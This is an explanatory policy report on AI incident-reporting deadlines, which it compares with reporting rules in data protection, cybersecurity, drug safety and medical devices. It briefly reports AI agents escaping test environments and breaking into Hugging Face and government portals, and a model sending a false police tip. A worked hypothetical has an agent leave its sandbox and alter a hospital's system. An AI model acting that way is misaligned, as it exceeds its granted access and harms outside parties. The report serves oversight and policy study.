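# Mandatory incident reporting deadlines and their effects on AI oversight

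## Incident reports, deadlines and the people who rely on them

An incident report is a notice that a company sends to an authority after something it makes or runs has failed. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have long filed such reports. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois extended the practice to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a legal computing threshold. Most of these laws set a reporting deadline, which is the longest time allowed between a defined starting event and the first report. In AI law, these deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days.

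One failure of the kind these lawmakers had in mind happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Most of what outsiders know about an event like that comes from the developer and the victim.

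The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes incident reporting from two activities that people often confuse with it in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is the continuing exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments. Incident response is containing a failure and repairing the damage. An incident report goes one way, from company to authority, after an event that meets a set definition.

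### The five parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has five parts: what the company must report, the trigger that starts the clock, the deadline, the recipient, and the follow-up. Two other lists have no entry for the trigger or the deadline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names four things to specify: the events, the information about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare nine US industries along seven dimensions, including the anonymity of reporters and what the recipient does next.

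Most legal definitions of what a company must report are based on harm. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers events that lead to death, serious harm to health or property, or a few other listed outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves out near misses, the failures that could have caused reportable harm but did not. Voluntary guidelines from three US federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), instead define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The choice of definition makes a large difference to the number of reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer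 than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

A reporting deadline may start when a company becomes aware of an incident, reasonably believes that one occurred, or judges it material. Many countries have no trigger written for AI and rely on duties from data protection or finance. As a result, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), an AI incident that involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not trigger any deadline, however severe it is. Under Korea's guidance for financial firms, by contrast, a mere concern that an incident may occur is enough to start the deadline.

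A deadline can be the same for every incident or vary with severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a sliding scale, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

Incident reports can go to a regulator with the power to punish or to a body without that power. In US aviation, for example, pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes their names. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim add that a railroad system modeled on it attracted only 23 of some 800 companies, so this arrangement does not guarantee participation. The recipient also needs a dedicated address for reports. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox when one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare,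 Australia's public health insurer.

The fifth part is follow-up reports, which correct an initial report that may be incomplete and explain the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the initial report in the European Commission's template covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definite root cause is left to the final report. California's law is looser. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer "may" amend its initial report when it learns more.

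### Emergency response, learning and enforcement

Authorities want incident reports for three purposes: emergency response, learning across companies, and enforcement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that its government should learn of new AI harms through reporting rather than from the news. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* lists the think tank's intended uses: coordinating the response where speed is critical, investigating root causes, and spotting early signs of larger harm. Wei and Heim add accountability, meaning a regulator can make a company answer for what happened.

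Emergency response requires a reporting deadline measured in hours. People who have to warn a hospital or block a network address need to know right away which system is misbehaving, whether it is still running and whom to phone, but they can learn why it failed later.

Nearly everything other developers can learn from an incident report comes from its explanation of the cause. They can act on "this kind of training led the agent to treat access controls as faults", but can do very little with "an agent left its test environment". Finding a cause takes weeks, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members are the companies that would have to file, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, but the warning is sound for final reports. It applies much less to a short first notice that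 doesn't have to give a cause.

To enforce a deadline, a regulator must be able to prove that a company missed it, so the event that starts the clock must leave a record. Enforcement also benefits from a written account made early, before staff leave and logs expire, though the inquiry that follows may take months. Some evidence suggests that the threat of enforcement works. A study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average.

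Learning from incidents and enforcing rules are conflicting goals. Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both, because a company that expects a fine has reason to write as little as it can. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, makes the same point about AI. A candid report sets out which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for. A long deadline gives engineers time to find the cause, but it also lets lawyers edit their account of it.

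### An invented failure, from day 0 to day 60

Suppose a developer is testing an agent by having it repair faults in a copy of a hospital's appointment system. A misconfigured network filter lets the agent reach the internet. At 3 a.m. on day 0, the agent finds a password in public code, logs in to the hospital's real system and changes the settings for appointment reminders. An automatic monitor flags odd traffic at 10 a.m., and an engineer reads the alert and stops the test.

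At 24 hours the developer knows that an agent sent traffic to an address outside the test, but not whose address it was, whether the agent got in, or whether other agents did the same. A report at this stage would be only a few lines long, but it could still be the most useful one to the hospital, whose reminders have stopped going out.

By 72 hours, engineers have read the logs of that one test and phoned the hospital. They know that the agent used a working password and changed settings. They mistakenly believe that this was the only stray test, and they would repeat that mistake in a report.

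By day 15 they have found the faulty filter and searched older tests, finding four more in which an agent got out. The company deletes detailed logs after 30 days, so the logs for two of those four tests no longer exist. The hospital has counted 600 reminders it never sent. Nobody knows yet whether a missed appointment hurt anyone.

On day 52 the hospital tells the developer that one patient who missed an appointment is now in intensive care. By day 60 the developer has rerun the task many times and traced the behaviour to how it rewarded the agent for clearing error messages during training. Other developers who train agents similarly could now check for the same problem.

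The date of the legal deadline in this story depends far more on what starts the clock than on the number of days allowed. If the clock starts when the engineer reads the alert, a 72-hour deadline produces a report on day 3 that gives the wrong number of escapes and does not mention harm. Without a follow-up, that report would mislead its readers. If the clock starts only when the developer learns of serious harm, on day 52, a 15-day deadline expires on day 67. By then the developer has finished its investigation, and the authority has had no part in handling the emergency.

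The hypothetical developer was also lucky to notice the incident within seven hours. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Hoefer describes a real case in which detection took much longer. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about the incident in early October. A deadline that starts at detection would have covered only the last few days of that delay.

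Developers can also withhold what they know at the 72-hour stage until the day-60 stage. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its handling of the aftermath. Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

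### Auditors and regulators

Auditors, as well as regulators, check on developers. An auditor here is an independent person or body with access to a developer's models, safety practices or records, including outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards. They insist on deep access to non-public information because tests of a public product may miss what isn't visible from the outside.

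Regulators have access by law and can demand documents and impose penalties. Auditors usually get access by contract, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees the terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Auditors have technical skill and time with the systems, which many public agencies lack, and Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law in similar terms, with companies holding most of the expertise and disclosing their evidence, and public bodies verifying their claims.

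Court orders and auditors' on-site access both depend on what the developer recorded. In the hypothetical case, two of the escapes left no detailed logs, and neither method could recover them. This is why GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from an AI governance research institute, recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. Guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA also include retaining evidence, but they are voluntary.

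Auditors also depend on disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to prompt a new review, because an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. An auditor who never hears of an incident has no reason to start that review. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

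### Missing reports and over-reporting

A reporting system can fail because reports are missing. Companies sometimes don't detect an incident, sometimes detect it and stay silent, and sometimes find that the law does not cover it. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the break-in at Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. According to GovAI, California officials said the break-in itself fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

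Unreported incidents are hard to count because an authority's files contain only what somebody reported, so researchers need an independent source to compare the files with. Wei and Heim cite a study that used such a source in aviation to estimate that 91% of collisions between animals and commercial aircraft were reported to the official system, but there is no comparable figure for AI incidents.

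The opposite failure is over-reporting, in which companies file so many minor or uncertain reports that the important ones become hard to find. A short deadline can encourage this, because a company that cannot yet tell whether an event qualifies may file to be safe. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason for narrow definitions and would leave near misses to voluntary channels, while GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover them. Much of their disagreement is about which failure is the greater risk. The AI cases of 2026 favour GovAI's position because they involve missing reports, whereas the worry about a flood of trivial ones comes mainly from other industries. Even so, an authority with a handful of staff could not read thousands of near-miss reports and would need some way to sort them by severity.

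### Borrowing evidence from older fields

California's law has been in force only since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027, so nobody can yet compare years of AI reports filed under different deadlines. Evidence on how deadlines change behaviour has to come from fields that have had them for longer, mainly cybersecurity, medicine and vehicle safety. Each field differs from AI in some way that affects how its evidence applies to AI.

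Drug reactions recur, and the drug stays chemically the same while reports accumulate. One patient's liver failure may be chance, but fifty similar reports suggest that the drug is the cause. If one report is late or has little detail, the damage is limited because others will follow. An AI agent, by contrast, may fail in a particular way once, and the developer may have changed the model before a second report arrives. AI failures can also recur, however, because thousands of copies of one model can share a flaw. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such repeats count as one incident or many.

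A company that reports a cyberattack is usually describing something an outsider did to it. It may have to answer for weak security, but it also has an attacker to blame and may want the government's help. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. Cybersecurity guidance has to be adapted for control incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's incident-response guidelines as a future task.

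An AI developer may thus be both the main witness to a failure and the party at fault. Carmakers have long been in that position, so vehicle safety is the closer comparison on motives. Wei and Heim recount that when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had denied.

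## Reporting deadlines in cybersecurity and drug safety

For decades, drug makers have had 15 days to report serious side effects. Since 2018, an organisation that loses control of Europeans' personal data has generally had 72 hours to tell a regulator. These deadlines are hard to compare directly because the period starts from a different event under each law.

### Data breaches under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contains the best-known 72-hour deadline. Article 33 requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the national data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A controller that takes longer must give reasons. Breaches include the theft, loss, destruction or unauthorised alteration of personal data.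 The controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

The notice must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the remedy. Few controllers know all of this by the third day, so Article 33 lets them send the information in phases and sets no date for the last one. Controllers must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those they decide not to report. An authority can later inspect that record to check whether a decision not to report was right, which it could not do from its own files because they don't include unreported breaches.

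"Aware" could mean anything from the first alarm to the end of an inquiry. Under the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before that, it may investigate for a short period without starting the 72 hours. The moment of awareness is much harder to date for a suspected intrusion than for a lost USB stick, where the controller becomes aware when it realises the stick is gone, even if it cannot tell whether anyone has read the files.

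Contractors add another delay. A company that handles data for a controller must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but Article 33 sets no limit in hours. The Board considers the controller aware of the breach when the contractor notifies it.

The EU may soon change its 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, as Conventus Law summarises it, companies would have 96 hours, would report only breaches likely to cause a "high risk", and would file through a single entry point. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May appears to have restored 72 hours. The national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and it proposes 96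 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). None of this is law yet. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members agree their own position, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

EU governments rejected the Commission's proposal for a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through which a company could satisfy several laws with one filing. Several governments objected that this would complicate incident response and could endanger information systems and national security, according to a Council of the EU note of 1 June 2026. They prefer an entry point in each country, with ENISA running only an information service. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they also want common rules for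 incidents that cross borders.

The higher threshold would probably affect what regulators learn more than the extra day would. At present, a controller must report a breach unless it judges a risk unlikely. Under the Commission's proposal, it would report only if it judged a high risk likely, so authorities would no longer receive reports of moderately severe breaches. The GDPR already requires companies to tell the people affected when a breach is likely to pose a high risk, so regulators would learn of roughly the same breaches as those people do. The May draft would have the European Data Protection Board publish lists of circumstances that do and do not amount to a high risk, which would leave companies less room to judge their own breaches leniently.

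### NIS2's three stages

NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, covers operators of important services such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. Article 23 requires them to report each "significant" incident in stages.

The company sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. In it, the company has to state only whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the company sends a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, plus any technical traces of the attack. It sends a final report, with the likely root cause and the remedies, within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on then, the company sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month after it has dealt with the incident.

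The authority, in turn, should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on containing the damage. This gives a company under attack some reason to report early besides avoiding a fine or the liability that NIS2 places on managers.

An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, so some near misses count. Because these terms are vague, the Commission issued a regulation in 2024 setting numerical thresholds for cloud providers and certain other digital businesses. One threshold is a direct loss, actual or possible, of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

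Banks and insurers follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which unusually sets two deadlines for the first notice. A bank must send it within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. The second deadline keeps the bank from postponing the classification. In its May draft, the Council of the EU describes the financial sector as a forerunner in incident reporting and suggests the sector's standard templates as a model for the other laws.

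### CIRCIA and the unfinished definitions

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It requires companies in critical sectors to report an incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

Private companies do not yet have to send CISA either report, because the duty depends on a final rule that was still pending at the White House on 10 November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily.

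Congress set both reporting deadlines in the statute but left CISA to define which companies and incidents they cover, which has taken more than four years. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It then aimed for May 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), and later for September. The draft final rule went to the White House on 1 October. Its text is not public, as Wiley noted that month in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so nobody outside government knows how much CISA has changed its proposal.

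*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that the proposal would cover any organisation in 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, along with smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. An incident would be reportable if it caused a substantial loss of data or systems, seriously affected safety, significantly disrupted operations, or came through a significant compromise of a supplier or other third party. The affected system would not have to be critical. At public meetings in June 2026, several speakers warned that organisations would send CISA too many low-value reports. The speakers largely represented organisations that would have to file, so they had a stake in the outcome, but CISA took the warning seriously enough to keep asking them for objective criteria it could use instead.

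Participants also complained that 72 hours was too short for the amount of information CISA wanted. CISA replied that a company could file what it knew and send a supplemental report when it learned something substantially new. Fein and colleagues read this as a sign that the agency will insist on speed but may relax its requirements for content.

Duplicate reports remain a problem. CIRCIA exempts a company that must already send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a substantially similar timetable, provided that the agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. The proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. A publicly traded hospital chain could have to report the same intrusion to CISA within 72 hours, to investors within four business days and to the health department within 60 days. In return, CIRCIA limits how regulators and courts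 may use what a company reports.

### Public disclosure under the SEC rule

A 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, requires the report to investors. A listed company must publish a notice about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

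The SEC's deadline of four business days starts when the company itself decides that an incident is material. The SEC recognized that companies could delay this decision, so it requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but it set no fixed time limit. A company might take three days or five weeks to decide. If it decides that the incident is immaterial, this rule requires no notice.

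The notice covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can omit technical details that would help an attacker. When a fact is missing, the company has to say so and amend the notice within four business days of learning it. The US Attorney General can postpone publication, at first for up to 30 days, if publishing would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Unlike the other rules here, this one makes the first report public immediately, so an auditor or a rival can read it on the same day as the regulator.

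### The four facts behind a drug report

Reporting deadlines start much earlier in a company's reasoning under drug safety law than under cybersecurity law. A report about a side effect is valid when it includes an identifiable patient, an identifiable person reporting, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. International guidance set this minimum in 1994, and regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan added it to their own rules.

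The standard for each fact is low. An identifiable person need not be named, and an age or a set of initials is enough for the patient. No proof is needed that the drug caused the reaction. Under EU guidance, when a doctor or patient contacts a company unprompted about a reaction, the contact itself counts as a sign that they suspect the drug, and the company cannot drop the report because it disagrees. If one of the four facts is missing, the company must try to obtain it and keep the incomplete report on file for its own safety reviews.

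In the EU, "day zero" is the day anyone working for the company, including a sales representative or contractor, receives the four facts. For a drug on the market, the company then has 15 days to report a serious reaction and 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurred in the EU. A reaction is serious if it kills or disables the patient, threatens the patient's life, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes a birth defect. Significant new information about a case starts a new reporting period.

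The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also sets a 15-day deadline for drugs on the market, but only for reactions that are both serious and unexpected, meaning not listed on the drug's label. Known side effects go into periodic reports. The FDA therefore gets fewer urgent reports than it would under the European rule, and those it gets are more likely to contain something new. However, a sudden rise in a known side effect may take longer to detect.

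### Clinical trials and medical devices

In a clinical trial, the sponsor, usually the drug's developer, has less time. If an unexpected reaction kills a participant or threatens their life, and there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, the EU's trials regulation requires the sponsor to report it within 7 days of learning of it. The deadline for other serious and unexpected reactions is 15 days. A sponsor that sends an incomplete report on day 7 has 8 more days to complete it. The doctors running the trial generally have to tell the sponsor about a serious event within 24 hours, which limits the kind of delay that can occur when contractors report breaches under the GDPR.

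The shorter period makes sense because doctors know little about a drug in trials. One death among 200 participants may be the first warning, and the sponsor can stop giving the drug the same day. A new frontier model is more like a drug in trials than a drug that has been on sale for ten years, so the 7-day rule is the closer precedent for the model's most severe failures.

Under US clinical trial rules, sponsors must report a fatal or life-threatening reaction within 7 days of first receiving the information. They must report other serious reactions within 15 days of determining that the information qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that takes three weeks to make that determination can therefore report 36 days after receiving the information and still be on time.

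Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets three reporting deadlines for makers of medical devices such as pacemakers. Manufacturers must report a serious threat to public health within 2 days, a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health within 10 days, and any other serious incident within 15 days. Each deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, which according to EU guidance is when any of its employees or representatives first receives the information.

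Under Article 87, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the normal period. The regulation's definition of a serious incident includes events that "might have led" to death or serious harm, so a pacemaker fault that a nurse catches in time counts. The EU AI Act's definition of the same term does not include the words "might have led".

### How the triggers compare

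| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller becomes aware of a breach | 72 hours, where feasible | In phases, no fixed date |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours from awareness, then a final report one month after that notification |
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Company reasonably believes an incident occurred, or pays a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Promptly, when it learns something substantially new |
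| SEC rule | Company decides the incident is material | 4 business days | 4 business days after learning a missing fact |
| EU medicines on sale | Any employee or contractor receives the four facts | 15 days if serious, 90 days if not | Same period again after significant new information |
| EU medicines in trials | Sponsor becomes aware of a serious, unexpected suspected reaction | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 days | 8 more days to complete a 7-day report |
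| EU medical devices | Manufacturer becomes aware of the incident or threat | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | Complete report, no fixed date |

The triggers differ in how much a company may assess before the clock starts. A ransom payment requires no assessment, since the company knows when it paid and the transfer is timestamped. Receiving the four facts about a drug reaction requires almost none. "Reasonable belief" under CIRCIA allows a preliminary look at the evidence, which CISA, in its 2024 proposal, expected would usually take hours, not days. The GDPR's "reasonable degree of certainty" sounds more demanding than CIRCIA's standard, so the same evidence could start the CIRCIA clock before the GDPR one. The SEC's trigger allows the most assessment, because a company has to understand an incident fairly well before it can estimate what investors would think of it.

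Suppose an American drug company sells a blood thinner in Europe, along with an app that reminds patients when to take it. On Monday 2 March 2026, a nurse in Lyon tells the company's sales representative that a 70-year-old woman is in hospital with internal bleeding after following the app's reminders. The representative now has a reporter, a patient, a drug and a reaction, so day zero is 2 March and the 15-day deadline falls on 17 March.

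The app's engineers assume they are dealing with a software bug. On 18 March one of them notices log-ins from an unknown account, and at noon on Friday 20 March the team confirms that an intruder has changed patients' dosing schedules. The company is now aware of a personal data breach, so its 72-hour deadline under the GDPR is noon on Monday 23 March, six days after the "15-day" drug report was due. If the incident is significant under NIS2, the 24-hour early warning is due on 21 March, also after the drug report. On 25 March the company's executives decide that the incident is material, which gives the company four business days, until 31 March, to disclose it under the SEC's rules.

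The drug regulator would hear first, but it would learn only that a patient on a blood thinner had bled, which is a well-known side effect. The report might not mention the app. In the United States, the same case could have waited for a periodic report because bleeding is listed on the drug's label.

A data protection authority could also argue that the company should have looked for an intruder in the first week of March. Under the GDPR, controllers should be able to establish quickly whether a breach has taken place. But the authority would have to prove what a diligent company would have known and when, while a drug inspector who suspects a late report needs only the representative's call log.

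The disadvantage of such a low threshold for reporting is the number of reports it produces. The FDA receives roughly two million reports of side effects a year, and many of them lack detail or duplicate others. Drug regulators can accept that because they don't rely on reading each report closely.

### What drug regulators have besides single reports

Regulators search their databases for drugs that appear unusually often with a particular reaction. They call a pattern worth investigating a "signal". One common method is the proportional reporting ratio, for which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed widely used thresholds in 2001. It sorts all the reports in a database into four groups: those with the drug and the reaction (*a*), with the drug and some other reaction (*b*), with other drugs and the reaction (*c*), and with other drugs and other reactions (*d*). The ratio is then

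PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)].

Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them (5%) mention liver failure. Among 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000 (1%) mention it, so the ratio of the two percentages is 5. This example meets all three criteria that Evans and colleagues used to treat a drug and a reaction as a possible signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a value of at least 4 on a standard statistical test (chi-squared), which made chance an unlikely explanation.

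The ratio is based on counts of reports rather than patients, so it cannot give the actual risk. A newspaper story about liver failure can raise the ratio within weeks by prompting more people to report cases. Regulators therefore respond to a signal by reading the individual cases and, where possible, studying medical records. EU guidance gives a company three working days to notify regulators once it establishes that a signal is an urgent safety issue. This is much shorter than the 15 days allowed for a single case, but the three days begin only after the company has done its analysis.

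Periodic safety reports include an estimate of how many people took the drug, which single reports lack. Twenty cases of liver failure are far more worrying among 5,000 patients than among five million. The company must also summarise every relevant study and reassess whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. In the EU, these reports are by default due every six months for a new drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. The company must report even if it thinks nothing went wrong during the period, when no incident would have triggered a report. Medical device law similarly requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, even when none of them would be reportable alone.

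AI developers could estimate exposure better than drug companies do, because they can count how often people use a model and for what. Signal detection would be harder to copy, because it needs thousands of reports that describe failures in the same vocabulary. Drug regulators have a standard medical dictionary with tens of thousands of terms, but AI has no equivalent in general use.

EU law also requires each company that markets medicines to have a qualified person responsible for drug safety, who must live and work in the EU. This person oversees the system for collecting and reporting side effects, must be reachable at all times, and has their name and contact details on file with the authorities. The company must also keep a master file describing the system, including who receives reports, which contractors handle them and how the company checks that they go out on time. Authorities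 can request a copy at any time, and the company must provide it within seven days. Inspectors can therefore examine how a company would handle a serious reaction before one happens.

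## Reporting deadlines in AI law

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models and doesn't specify a number of days. Only Article 55 has much practical effect so far, because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. In the United States, the binding deadlines are in state law. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when someone's life is at risk, and New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027.

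### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to the "provider" of a high-risk system, which is usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

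Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires a provider to report an incident immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident at the latest, even if it is still looking for the cause.

The limit is 10 days when someone has died, but a provider must report the death as soon as it suspects its system caused it. The limit is 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people in several member states.

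The wording does not make clear when the 15 days begin. They run from when the provider becomes aware of "the serious incident", and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore claim that it was not aware of a serious incident until it knew that its system had led to the harm. The text does not rule out this reading, although it would make the 15-day limit pointless, because a provider with that knowledge must already report immediately.

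The reporting period can also start, "where applicable", when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If an AI controller badly damages a water treatment plant on Monday and the water company does not tell the controller's manufacturer until Thursday, the manufacturer's 2-day deadline may have passed before it heard of the problem. Article 26 of the Act reduces this risk by requiring deployers to inform the provider immediately.

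A provider may send an incomplete initial report and complete it later, with no fixed deadline for doing so. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

Medical device manufacturers have the same three reporting periods, but their duty is stricter in several ways. They have 10 days to report an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, while an AI provider has 15 days to report a serious injury. They must report once a causal link is "reasonably possible", a lower standard than the AI Act's "reasonable likelihood". A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the normal period, and Article 73 has no equivalent rule. The AI Act covers more kinds of harm, including breaches of fundamental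 rights, which device manufacturers do not have to report.

The medical device rules take precedence over Article 73 where both could apply. If a hospital's diagnostic software is a medical device and misses a tumour, its manufacturer reports the case to the device regulator. Article 73 would require a report only if the software had infringed fundamental rights, for instance by unlawfully discriminating between patients. The same limit applies to certain other providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law.

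### When Article 73 will have an effect

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU had published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

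The postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date did not move. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the test for whether a system is high-risk is in Section 1. Until that test takes effect, it is hard to see which incidents a provider would have to report under Article 73. The regulation does not state this result, and an authority could dispute it, but it follows from how the provisions fit together. The deployer's duty to warn the provider is in Section 3, so it is postponed as well.

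Some systems may stay outside Article 73 for much longer. Under the text the EU adopted, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the new date only if its design changes significantly after that. Cuatrecasas explains that selling a single unit before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launches CV-screening software in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without having to report serious incidents. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

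The amendments also change who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as part of a wider transfer of enforcement to the AI Office. The deadlines stay the same, and the AI Office must pass the information to the national authority where the provider is based. National authorities remain responsible for some categories, including AI for critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products.

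The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the guidance does not appear to be final. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice dated 26 September 2025, published a draft with a reporting template and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission still labelled it a draft on its page in May 2026. The delay matters little while so few systems can be high-risk. The draft would not help developers of general-purpose models, because the European Commission (2025) excluded their reports from it.

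### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach it since August 2026.

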